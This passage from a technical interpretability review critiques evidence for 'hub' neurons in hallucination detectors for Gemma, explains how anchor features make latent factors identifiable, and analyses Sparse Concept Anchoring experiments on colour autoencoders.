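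Varying the penalty is more revealing. A strong penalty leaves only the most useful inputs, so a hub should be among the first neurons to appear as the penalty weakens. L20:N4288 had no weight under the strongest penalties, where $C$ was 0.3 or less. It ranked first at $C = 1$, fifth at $C = 3$ and eleventh at $C = 10$. In *Week 2*, Nguyen reports that the detector was already 69.5% accurate without this neuron and reached 80.5% at $C = 3$ with 219 neurons. However, the neuron's score of 3 out of 9 depends on which values of $C$ he tried. It was present at all three of the weakest penalties, so testing more weak penalties would have raised its score.

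The 1.03-point drop in accuracy amounts to 8 of the 780 test answers. Nguyen appears to have set one of the detector's inputs to zero, rather than a neuron inside Gemma. If so, the result shows that the detector can work without L20:N4288, but it doesn't show what Gemma would do without it.

His interpretation of the correlation is also doubtful. The neuron most correlated with L20:N4288 had no weight in the detector, which he takes as a sign that the penalty kept one neuron to represent a correlated group. But their correlation was 0.492, so each neuron accounts for only 24% of the variance in the other. Even a high correlation would not have been evidence against a co-activation hub, since such a hub should correlate strongly with many units.

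The large weight could also be due to small inputs. A neuron's contribution to the detector is its weight multiplied by its input, so a neuron whose inputs are ten times smaller than another's needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, and the L1 penalty on that weight is ten times higher. Unless Nguyen rescaled the inputs to have equal spread, a neuron with small inputs would get no weight under a strong penalty and a large one under a weaker penalty, as L20:N4288 did.

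Together, the tests are good evidence that this neuron is not central to the detector. They provide little evidence about whether it is a hub inside Gemma, because none of them measured what the neuron influences.

### Why an L1 penalty keeps one of a group

Suppose neurons A and B both predict whether an answer is false. Their correlation with each other is 0.9. A's correlation with the target is 0.60, and B's is 0.55. Both activations and the target have mean 0 and variance 1. Training minimises half the average squared error plus $0.2(|w_A| + |w_B|)$.

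An input gets a weight only if its covariance with the remaining error would otherwise exceed 0.2. Using A alone, the best weight is $0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40$. The covariance between B and the remaining error is then $0.55 - 0.9 \cdot 0.40 = 0.19$. This is just under 0.2, so B gets a weight of exactly zero although it predicts the target almost as well as A. An L2 penalty, which uses the squares of the weights, gives a different result. The last column shows the weights with a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_A^2 + w_B^2)$:

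| Sample | Correlation with target: A / B | L1 weights: A / B | L2 weights: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| Second | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0 / 0.40 | 0.18 / 0.22 |

A small change in the data reverses the L1 result, while the L2 weights barely change. If we weaken the L1 penalty from 0.2 to 0.05 in the first sample, B gets a weight of 0.03 and A gets 0.53, so A looks about twenty times as important as B.

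Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proposes combining the L1 and L2 penalties so that strongly correlated inputs tend to enter or leave the model together. *Random lasso* (2011) notes that an L1 method should select different members of a correlated group when given different samples from the same source. The method takes the union of those selections to recover more of the group.

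Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked for this effect in Gemma 3 4B, using trivia, biomedical questions and questions from web searches. Of the 22 H-neurons they found across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selected set. When they refitted the detector on resampled data, the average Jaccard similarity between the selected sets was only 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. When they ranked the neurons using an L2 penalty and took as many from the top as the L1 penalty had selected, at most a quarter of the H-neurons were among them. The idea that an L1 penalty picks representatives therefore fits these H-neurons better than L20:N4288, for which Nguyen found no correlation above 0.5.

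Even changing the random seed can change which neurons are selected. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on six subjects in five language models and repeated the training with five seeds. The sets of neurons selected with different seeds had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467, which they regard as evidence of a genuine signal. But at that similarity, if two sets are the same size, more than a third of the neurons in each are missing from the other.

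Their detectors also worked much worse on other subjects, with the average AUC falling from 0.783 to 0.563. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, with AUCs between 0.626 and 0.868, but all three of their datasets consist of factual questions, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi included moral judgements and faults in computer code.

A detector can also depend on something that merely accompanies hallucination. When Nguyen averaged activity over whole responses, 36 of his 38 neurons tracked response length more strongly than truth. The detector he tested on new questions may be less affected if, like the original, it uses only the answer tokens.

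### Units that are active very often

A unit that is active on a large share of tokens will co-occur with almost everything. For units $i$ and $j$ that are active independently at rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, the expected number of coincidences in $N$ tokens and its standard deviation are

$$E_{ij} = N p_i p_j, \qquad s_{ij} = \sqrt{N p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}.$$

If a latent is active on 30% of the tokens in a million-token text, an unrelated latent that fires on 1,000 tokens should coincide with it about 300 times, give or take 14. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 1,000 tokens should coincide about once. If we linked every pair that coincides at least 100 times, the frequent latent would become a hub without being related to anything.

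Dividing the observed count by $E_{ij}$ corrects for this but can produce the opposite error when latents fire rarely. If two latents each fire on 100 tokens and the expected count is 0.01, a single coincidence is 100 times the expected count. Requiring a minimum count as well helps avoid this error. The formula also treats tokens as independent, but activations often come in runs. A better baseline is to shift one latent's series of activations by a random number of tokens and count again, which keeps the runs intact.

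A dense latent, one that fires often, can still represent something real. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested this by removing the subspace of an SAE's dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When the experimenters instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, so the dense latents are unlikely to be an accident of one dictionary width.

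Many of these latents don't organise concepts. Some track how far the token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token. One that is active on 16% of tokens promotes or suppresses words that start with R. These latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents for one line in activation space. A graph of latents could therefore show two hubs where the model has only one direction.

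Other dense latents seem to represent whatever the current text is about. In one text, a pair of them distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The experimenters steered the model along such pairs, and another language model judged which side each continuation matched. For the pairs that worked best, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when its examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A graph built from many texts could link such a latent to hundreds of concepts, even though the latent may represent only one or two at a time.

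### Points that are close to everything

Graphs that link units with similar directions can have false hubs for a different reason. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied how often a point appears on other points' lists of $k$ nearest neighbours. The average is always $k$, but in high-dimensional data a few points can appear on a great many lists while others appear on none. This effect, called hubness, can occur in random data.

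Suppose random points in 100 dimensions have each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their squared distances from the centre average 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A fairly central point, with a squared distance of 72 from the centre, has an average squared distance of $72 + 100 = 172$ to the other points, compared with 200 for a typical point. This difference of 28 is large, because the squared distances from a typical point to all the others have a standard deviation of only about 24, and it favours the central point with respect to all the other points at once. In two dimensions, being central matters much less, because a point near the edge usually has closer neighbours around it.

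The directions of SAE latents all have length 1, so none is nearer to the origin than another, but a similar problem can arise if their mean $\bar u$ is nonzero. The average cosine similarity between a direction $v$ and all the directions in the dictionary is $v \cdot \bar u$, so a latent that points roughly along $\bar u$ will look similar to many others. That shared part may be meaningful, as it was when the average of "dog", "cat" and "horse" was "animal", but it may also be a meaningless offset. One can subtract $\bar u$ from every direction, rescale the results to length 1, and check whether the latent is still a hub. Random vectors with the same mean and spread also show how many neighbours the largest hub would have by chance.

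### Interventions that do too much

Interventions can also create false hubs, because amplifying a unit or setting it to zero can push activations outside their usual range. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is why compliance sometimes fell when they scaled the H-neurons further.

Nguyen found a more ordinary explanation for one such fall. The grading program couldn't read answers that gave the text of an option instead of its letter. Gemma gave 150 such answers on a multiple-choice test when he tripled the H-neurons' activations, compared with 9 when he set them to zero. Matching 140 of the 150 to their options raised the measured compliance rate from 63.6% to 72.1%.

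Large changes to a unit's activation can also hide what it does. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a neuron that slightly favoured the names of people and things within a narrow range of activation. Ablating the neuron or changing its activation by a large amount in either direction sharply reduced this effect. The post also found that a few neurons had a disproportionate effect. A reader objected in a comment that anyone who ranks thousands of neurons by their estimated effect should expect to find a small set with a large effect, even if the neurons are random.

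The choice of control is important. Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. When they suppressed random neurons from the same layers instead, accuracy was 48.2%. If both experiments started from the same accuracy, 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost were not specific to the H-neurons. The reported significance test compares the suppressed model with the normal one, so it doesn't show that suppressing H-neurons did more damage than suppressing random neurons.

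Nguyen's control gives better evidence for his group of 38 neurons. Each increase of 1 in their scaling factor raised Gemma's compliance with misleading passages by an average of 2.09 points, compared with 0.02 for eight random sets of the same size. The outcome changed with the scaling factor on only 138 of 1,000 questions. He also tried SAE latents that detected hallucinations slightly better than the neurons did, with an AUC of 0.848. Steering with them had almost no effect on compliance, so a unit can be a good detector of a behaviour without controlling it.

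Random neurons are a weak comparison if most of them are nearly inactive, and even matching on activity may not be enough. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found that in five language models, methods that estimate a neuron's effect on the output were much better than activity or magnitude at identifying neurons the model could do without. Ideally, one would search the random neurons and the supposed hubs in the same way for the neurons whose removal does the most damage, then compare those from each group on new data.

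### Checks for a claimed hub

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks as a minimum standard: correlations with unselected neurons, stability under resampling, agreement between L1 and L2 penalties, ablation of control neurons, and overlap across datasets and models. For example, they would question a claim if more than about 30% of the selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one, but they describe their thresholds as rough guidelines. These checks were designed for detectors, so a claim about a hub needs several others.

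| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Refit with an L2 penalty and several penalty strengths | One member of a correlated group looks uniquely important |
| Repeat with new samples, random seeds and dictionary widths | The hub exists in only one fit |
| Compare co-occurrence with what activity rates predict | A unit seems related to others because it is often active |
| Recompute correlations without the first token | A few extreme values create the links |
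| Subtract the mean direction and compare with random vectors | A direction has many neighbours because of hubness |
| Compare inputs of equal length and similar wording | The unit tracks something that accompanies the concept |
| Replace the unit with typical values and try small changes | The damage comes from values the model never normally sees |
| Ablate controls chosen by an equally thorough search | A search through many units turns up a large effect by chance |
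| Test unrelated abilities and read the failed answers | General damage or a grading error looks like a specific effect |

One H-neuron has passed some of these tests. Cavus and colleagues found L16:N4146 in Gemma 3 4B with both trivia and biomedical questions, and again in MedGemma, a medical version of the model. It was one of four H-neurons shared by the trivia and biomedical datasets. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 0.0002 neurons on average, but this assumes a detector is equally likely to select any neuron, including those that hardly vary. L16:N4146 may still be a proxy for a group of correlated neurons, and Cavus and colleagues have not yet ablated it by itself.

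## When do anchor features make a representation identifiable?

If a detector selects different neurons each time someone refits it, more data might settle the choice. But some ambiguities would remain even with infinite data, because different hidden factors can produce the same observations. A model is identifiable if the observations determine the hidden factors. If they don't, an interpretation may describe only one of many sets of factors that fit the data equally well. Enough anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on exactly one factor, can rule out the alternatives.

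### Two codes for the same ratings

Suppose that a viewer's film ratings depend on two hidden factors, a taste for comedy ($z_1$) and a taste for action ($z_2$). Across viewers, the two tastes are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. If a comedy's rating is $z_1$ plus noise and an action film's is $z_2$ plus noise, the ratings also equal $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ plus the same noise. A viewer with $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 0$ has $u = v \approx 1.41$. The first code describes someone who likes comedies and is indifferent to action films, while the second describes someone who likes films in general and prefers comedies. Both codes predict the same ratings, so no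 number of ratings could determine which description is right.

Neural networks allow even more equivalent representations. If a decoder $f$ turns factors $z$ into data, then for any invertible function $h$, the factors $h(z)$ and the decoder $f(h^{-1}(\cdot))$ produce the same data. In a linear model, independent component analysis rules out rotations by assuming that the factors are independent and not normally distributed. A general nonlinear decoder needs further assumptions. One option, which also works for linear models, is to assume that anchor features exist.

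### Anchor words

*Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) traces the anchor assumption to work by Donoho and Stodden in 2003 on factorising non-negative data. The assumption became popular in topic modelling, which treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a probability distribution over words. In *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) assume that every topic has an anchor word, which has a reasonable probability in that topic and practically none in any other. For example, "soccer" could be an anchor word for sports. Most sports articles may not contain it, but an article that does is at least partly about sports. They consider this assumption mild because a vocabulary has thousands of words and a typical model has only 50 to 100 topics. They also note that topics fitted to real data usually have anchor words, although those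 topics came from heuristic methods and may not be the true ones.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, find the topics by counting which words appear in the same documents. Here is a made-up example with "soccer" as the anchor for sports and "ballot" as the anchor for politics. The figures are the chances that another word from the same document is "goal" or "vote":

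| Given the word | "goal" | "vote" |
|---|---|---|
| soccer | 5% | 1% |
| ballot | 1% | 5% |
| win | 4% | 2% |

Every use of "soccer" comes from the sports topic, so its row shows which words accompany that topic. The row for "win" must be a weighted average of the two anchor rows, here with weights of 75% and 25%, so three quarters of the uses of "win" come from sports. Geometrically, the anchors are the corners of the shape that contains all the rows. The algorithm finds them by repeatedly picking the row farthest from the space that its earlier picks span. It performed as well as a standard sampling method and ran at least ten times faster.

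One anchor word per topic is enough because probabilities can't be negative, so no mixture of topics can lie outside the region defined by the corners. Researchers have looked for weaker conditions, and *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (2016) describes a method meant to work without anchor words.

### Two anchors for each factor

In factor analysis, which allows negative values and noise, one anchor per factor is no longer enough. Bing, Bunea and colleagues (2017) study the linear model $x = Az + \text{noise}$ in *Adaptive Estimation in Structured Factor Models with Applications to Overlapping Clustering*. They require at least two anchors, which they call pure variables, for each factor. The variance of one anchor includes noise as well as the factor, while the covariance between two anchors contains only the factor they share.

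Statisticians have known since about 1950 that the data determine $A$ if one already knows which variables are pure. Bing and colleagues proved that the data also determine $A$ when neither the pure variables nor the number of factors is known. Their proof requires the variance of each factor to exceed the size of its covariance with any other factor. It also limits the size of the entries in $A$, so that no other variable responds more strongly to the factors than a pure variable does.

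To see how this works, take five films: two comedies, an action comedy and two action films. The two tastes still have variance 1, but now they have a correlation of 0.5. The ratings, apart from noise with variance 0.5, are $z_1$ for both comedies, $0.6z_1 + 0.3z_2$ for the action comedy and $z_2$ for both action films. The covariances are:

| | Comedy 1 | Comedy 2 | Action comedy | Action 1 | Action 2 |
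|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy 1 | – | **1.00** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Comedy 2 | **1.00** | – | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Action comedy | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Action 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | – | **1.00** |
| Action 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **1.00** | – |

The two comedies covary most with each other, as do the two action films, so these two pairs are the anchors. The action comedy covaries most with the comedies, but they covary more with each other than with it, so it isn't an anchor.

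The anchors determine the rest. The covariance of the two comedies gives the variance of $z_1$, which is 1. Each comedy's total variance is 1.5, so its noise variance is 0.5. The covariance between a comedy and an action film gives the covariance between the tastes, which is 0.5. If the action comedy is $az_1 + bz_2$ plus noise, its covariances with a comedy and an action film give $a + 0.5b = 0.75$ and $0.5a + b = 0.6$, so $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$. The anchor assumption excludes the rotated code because every film in that code depends on both $u$ and $v$.

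### The sparse VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that estimates the hidden factors of each example and a decoder network that rebuilds the example from them. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, add a list of weights $w_j$ for each observed variable $j$:

$$x_j = f_j(w_j \odot z) + \text{noise}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each factor is multiplied by its own weight, so a factor with a weight of zero has no effect on the variable. During training, a penalty pushes most weights towards zero. The resulting model is called a sparse VAE.

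The theorem assumes that every factor has at least two anchor features that depend on it through the same function, which may be nonlinear. It also limits how strongly other variables can respond to the factors. Finally, the variance of each factor must exceed the size of its covariance with any other factor, as in the linear case. Moran and colleagues illustrate the last condition with news articles. If every article about sports also discussed politics and vice versa, an anchor word for sports would be as closely correlated with one for politics as with another for sports.

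If the factors are normally distributed and these assumptions hold, infinite data determine the factors up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. A fitted model might therefore represent $z_1$ as $z_1^3$, but it can't mix $z_1$ with $z_2$.

The proof has two steps. The first takes the anchors as known. Each anchor is a noisy function of a single factor, so any other solution that fits equally well must have a factor that carries the same information. The second step finds the anchors by approximating the decoder with straight lines. Let $s_{jk}$ be the slope of variable $j$ with respect to factor $k$, and $C_{kk'}$ the covariance between factors $k$ and $k'$. If $j$ is an anchor for factor 1, its covariance with another variable $l$ is roughly

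$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_l) \approx s_{j1}\sum_{k} s_{lk}\,C_{1k}.$$

For the other anchor of factor 1, this covariance is $s_{j1}^2C_{11}$. For any other variable it is smaller, because the slopes add up to at most $s_{j1}$ (the second assumption) and $C_{1k}$ is smaller than $C_{11}$ for every other factor $k$ (the third). Two anchors of the same factor therefore covary more with each other than with any other variable, as the comedies did.

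The sparse VAE relies on the penalty to find a sparse solution. It doesn't search the covariances in this way, because that would require choosing how close two of them must be to count as equal. Moran and colleagues have no proof that training will reach the right solution.

### Experiments with the sparse VAE

Moran and colleagues tested whether the sparse VAE recovers known factors using artificial data with seven variables and two factors:

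$$(z_1,\; 2z_1,\; 3z_1^2,\; 4z_2,\; 5z_2,\; 6\sin z_2,\; 7z_1z_2)$$

The two true factors had a correlation of 0.6, and the sparse VAE and an ordinary VAE each started with five latent factors. The sparse VAE switched off three and recovered the true two, while the ordinary VAE recovered the second fairly well but not the first. At correlations from 0 to 0.8, with 25 datasets for each, the sparse VAE always separated the factors better than the ordinary VAE, though the sparse VAE got worse above 0.4. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test, because $z_1$ and $2z_1$ are not the same function.

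On real data, the sparse VAE had a modest advantage:

| Data | Measure | Sparse VAE | Ordinary VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 films rated by 100,000 users | Error on new data | 170.9 | 175.9 |
| 500 words in about 10,000 abstracts | Error on new data | 245.0 | 252.6 |
| 558 genes in 3,005 mouse brain cells | Accuracy of predicted cell type | 95% | 94% |

The error here is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. It can't test identifiability, because a rotated code would fit the data equally well. The factors were easy to interpret. One grouped *Alien* with *Gattaca*, and another grouped *Toy Story* with *Monsters, Inc.* Non-negative matrix factorisation, an older linear method, predicted new ratings less well but found similar groups.

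Moran and colleagues also expected the sparse VAE to outperform the ordinary VAE when the correlations between factors differ between training and test data. Its error was lower in all three versions of this test, but the gap was 2.2 both where the correlations differed most and where they differed least. The sparse VAE therefore seems to fit better in general rather than being especially resistant to such changes.

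### A more general proof

The covariance argument depends on the scale of the variables. If we doubled all ratings of the action comedy, its covariance with each comedy would rise to 1.5, above the 1.0 between the comedies, and the anchors would no longer stand out. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing whole rows of correlations. Two variables are anchors for the same factor if their rows are parallel (one is a multiple of the other) when we leave out the two variables' own columns.

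Covariances alone show this in the film example. Both comedies have the row (0.75, 0.50, 0.50). If we double the second comedy's ratings, its row becomes (1.5, 1, 1), which is still parallel to the first comedy's row. But the first comedy and the action comedy have the rows (1, 0.50, 0.50) and (0.75, 0.60, 0.60), which are not parallel.

The new theorem therefore allows the two anchors of a factor to differ by a constant multiple. Each anchor must always rise or always fall as the factor increases, which the first theorem didn't require. The factors no longer need to be normally distributed. The data also determine how many factors there are, which variables depend on which factors, and how much noise each variable has.

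The idea of parallel rows comes from Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp (2020), in *Detecting approximate replicate components of a high-dimensional random vector with latent structure*. If a second action comedy had the same mixture of tastes as the first, their rows would also be parallel, and the pair would look like anchors for a third factor. Bing and colleagues aim to separate such pairs from true anchors in linear models, whereas Moran and Krishnan exclude them by assumption.

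Moran and Krishnan also extend the model to several studies of the same variables, where some factors are shared and others are specific to one study. On 30 artificial datasets, their method recovered this structure better than a linear method did. This is expected, because a third of the variables were nonlinearly related to the factors.

They then applied it to the activity of 5,000 genes in blood platelets from 1,463 people, who were either healthy or in one of five disease groups. Of the gene sets for shared factors, 96% contained significantly more genes from at least one known biological process than chance would predict, compared with 56% of the sets for factors specific to one group. Moran and Krishnan attribute the difference to small sets, since 10 of the 60 group-specific sets had fewer than five genes. Leaving out all ten would raise the 56% only to about two thirds, so small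 sets can't explain the whole difference. Genes that are active together often share a function, so another way of grouping them might give similar results.

### Where the theory stops

An anchor feature is evidence of a factor, but it is not a hub or an organising unit, because the factor doesn't depend on it. Deleting "soccer" from the vocabulary would make the sports topic harder to find without changing which other words belong to it.

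The assumption also requires each variable to have a consistent meaning. Moran and colleagues say their model is unsuitable for images, because a given pixel can show anything. Words are more consistent, but many have several senses or occur in every kind of text. Their experiment on abstracts used only the 500 most frequent words, which probably left out many of the specialised words that make the best anchors. One factor's top words included "information", "complex" and "feature", none of which clearly belongs to a single topic.

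One could try to apply the theory to a language model's hidden state, with its coordinates as the observed variables and the model's features as the factors. Each feature would then need two coordinates that respond only to it, so GPT-2's 768 coordinates could support at most 384 features, but the largest dictionary that Clarke and colleagues used for GPT-2 has 49,152 latents. The anchor assumption cannot hold under superposition, where a model has more features than coordinates.

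*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that sparse autoencoders still have an identifiability problem, because a learned dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering any of the true features. Its remedy, feature anchoring, fixes some of the dictionary's features to known directions. On artificial data, these are a random selection of the true directions. On real data, they are the average representations of groups of inputs with related meanings. These anchors are hidden directions that a researcher chooses, like those set by a training loss, so the theorems about observed anchor features don't apply to them.

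## Can training fix a concept's place so that related concepts gather around it?

Researchers can know where a network keeps a concept by choosing the place before training. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, add terms to the loss that pull a concept towards a chosen direction, using labels on fewer than one in a thousand training examples. They claim that the concept ends up where they put it, so they can remove it without searching for it, and that related concepts end up near it. Experiments on small networks that handle colours support the first claim, but the claim about related concepts is doubtful because the related colours would probably have been close together even without the added terms.

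Choosing a concept's place in advance avoids relying on a later search, which may be incomplete. In *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*, a Manifund funding proposal with progress reports, Fraser argues that a network can spread a concept over several directions, so removing those a search finds may leave others intact. Fraser and Wielopolski add that networks become harder to reshape after early training.

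### The terms of the loss

Their network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The input $x$ is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. In the simpler of their two designs, an encoder with one hidden layer of 16 units turns the colour into four numbers, $z$, and a decoder of the same size turns these back into a colour, $\hat{y}$. In between, the network divides $z$ by its length:

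$$\hat{z} = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

In two dimensions, for example, $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Every colour therefore lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the similarity of two colours is the cosine of the angle between them. Fixing the length leaves one fewer dimension in which colours can vary. Just as a place on a globe in three-dimensional space is described by only two numbers, latitude and longitude, three colour channels need a sphere in at least four dimensions.

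Without further pressure, the colours bunch together in small regions of the sphere. A separation term spreads them out by penalising similar pairs in each batch of $B = 64$ samples:

$$\Omega_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} (\hat{z}_i \cdot \hat{z}_j)^{100}$$

The exponent makes this penalty fall very quickly as colours move apart. A pair with a cosine of 0.99, about 8 degrees apart, contributes $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A pair with a cosine of 0.9, about 26 degrees apart, contributes 0.000027, almost 14,000 times less. The term therefore stops colours from coinciding but lets similar ones stay close together.

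Four more terms position the concepts. The last column shows the value of each at the point $(0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)$, if the direction chosen for red is $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$:

| Term | Formula | Samples it applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | $1 - \hat{z}\cdot v$ | labelled "red" | 0.20 |
| Subspace (dimensions 1 and 2) | $\hat{z}_3^2 + \hat{z}_4^2$ | labelled "vibrant" | 0.36 |
| Anti-subspace (dimension 1) | $\hat{z}_1^2$ | all | 0.64 |
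| Anti-anchor (direction $-v$) | $\max(0, -\hat{z}\cdot v)$ | all | 0 |

The anchor term pulls samples towards a single direction, while the subspace term only confines them to certain dimensions. The subspace term suits concepts such as hue, which forms a circle and needs two dimensions. The last two terms repel. They need no labels, because they push every sample away from a region and so reserve it. The total loss adds everything to the reconstruction error:

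$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\Omega_{\text{sep}} + \sum_k \ell_k \lambda_k \Omega_k$$

Here $\Omega_k$ is one of the four positioning terms and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. The switch $\ell_k$ is 1 if the term applies to the sample and 0 otherwise.

The anchor and anti-subspace terms pull red in opposite directions. Pure red gets its label only 8% of the time, so if $c$ is its cosine with the anchor, the two terms cost it on average

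$$0.08\,\lambda_{\text{anchor}}(1-c) + \lambda_{\text{repel}}\,c^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $c = 0.04\,\lambda_{\text{anchor}}/\lambda_{\text{repel}}$. If we ignore the other terms, red reaches the anchor only if the anchor's weight is at least 25 times that of the repulsion, and such a weak repulsion might not clear the space. Fraser and Wielopolski avoid this problem by changing the weights during training. In the runs with repulsion, the repulsion starts strong, the anchor becomes dominant at about step 200 of 1,500, and the repulsion is close to zero from step 750. They found no fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments.

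### How sparse are the labels?

The labels are random, to imitate the noisy labels one might have for text. A colour with red, green and blue values $r$, $g$ and $b$ gets the label "red" with probability

$$p = 0.08\left[r\left(1 - \frac{g}{2} - \frac{b}{2}\right)\right]^8.$$

This is 8% for pure red, 0.8% for orange $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and 0.03% for pink $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$. On average, $83 \pm 8$ of the 96,064 training samples (about 0.09%) received the label.

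That percentage makes the supervision look sparser than it is. The samples are repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appears about 188 times, and there is roughly one label for every six distinct colours. When Fraser and Wielopolski published the paper at a workshop in 2026, they added "in our setting" to the claim about the number of labels.

The labels also fall on colours similar to red, especially those one or two grid steps away. Applying the formula to the whole grid gives an expected 86 labels, close to the reported number, and only about 15 of these fall on pure red. The loss therefore pulls red's nearest neighbours towards the anchor directly, so finding them there is weak evidence that an anchor attracts related concepts.

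### Suppressing red by hand

Suppression subtracts $(\hat{z}\cdot v)v$ from the activation. Take a made-up network with two dimensions, in which $v = (1, 0)$ and orange is at $(0.8, 0.6)$. The cosine is $0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 0 = 0.8$, so suppression gives

$$(0.8, 0.6) - 0.8\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.6).$$

The result has length 0.6, so it lies inside the sphere, where there were no training examples. Weight ablation is the permanent alternative. It sets to zero the encoder weights and bias that produce the first coordinate, along with the decoder weights that read it. This happens before normalisation, which stretches whatever remains back to length 1:

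| Colour | Original position | After suppression | After weight ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1.00, 0.04) | (0, 0.04) | (0, 1) |
| Orange | (0.80, 0.60) | (0, 0.60) | (0, 1) |
| Purple | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cyan | (−1.00, 0.04) | (0, 0.04) | (0, 1) |

After suppression, red is nearly at the centre of the sphere, so the decoder's output depends almost entirely on its biases. If these produce a middle grey, with all three channels at 0.5, each channel differs from pure red by 0.5, and the mean squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

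Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders with different random seeds for each of their main experiments. In the model they present for suppression, the error for red rose from 0.000 to 0.284. They call 0.25 a theoretical bound, but it is a prediction that assumes the decoder produces grey. Suppression did not measurably change the errors for the colours at right angles to red, which are lime, purple, black, grey and white.

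Cyan's error stayed at zero, even though cyan is opposite red and, according to the table, suppression should erase it too. The paper's appendix gives a second formula, which subtracts $\alpha(\hat{z}\cdot v)v$ with $\alpha = \max(0, \hat{z}\cdot v)$. This formula treats pure red the same way but subtracts less from partial matches, moving orange to $(0.16, 0.6)$, and it leaves anything with a negative cosine unchanged. Only the second formula fits the result for cyan. Since the anchor had not given red an axis of its own, cyan seems to have survived because of this one-sided rule.

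Fraser and Wielopolski measure selectivity as the $R^2$ between each colour's error after suppression and the square of its similarity to red. They calculate similarity from hue, saturation and brightness. Orange is 30 degrees from red on the colour wheel, and similarity falls to zero at 90 degrees, so orange scores $60/90 \approx 0.67$. They expect the error to grow with the square of similarity because suppression moves an activation by an amount proportional to its cosine with red, and the error squares that movement. The error for orange should then be about 44% of the error for red. The $R^2$ was 0.99 in the model they present.

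A high score therefore means the damage is predictable, not that it is confined to red. An intervention that erased red and left orange intact would score worse. This scoring method is a reasonable choice if orange counts as partly red, but a poor one for someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability and keep the harmless ones that resemble it.

### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

Weight ablation removes the whole axis, including the negative side. In the made-up example, red and cyan both keep only 0.04 of their original position, and normalisation magnifies this remainder 25 times. The direction of such a small remainder is more or less arbitrary, so the decoder could output almost any colour. The same thing happened in the trained autoencoder, as the changes in error show:

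| Colour | Suppression, attraction only | Ablation, attraction only | Suppression, with repulsion | Ablation, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | +0.00 | **+0.34** | +0.00 | +0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | +0.00 | +0.00 | +0.00 | +0.00 |

An anchor can determine where red goes without determining what else the axis represents. With attraction only, nothing stopped other colours from using the first axis. The extra labels in this experiment confined vibrant colours to the first two dimensions and arranged them in a wheel with cyan opposite red, but a network without those labels also lost cyan when Fraser and Wielopolski ablated the axis (+0.25). *Experiment 2.6*, a notebook from the same project, describes an attempt to delete "warmth" and treats the dimension as an axis from warm to cool colours, which fits the result better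 than calling the dimension "red".

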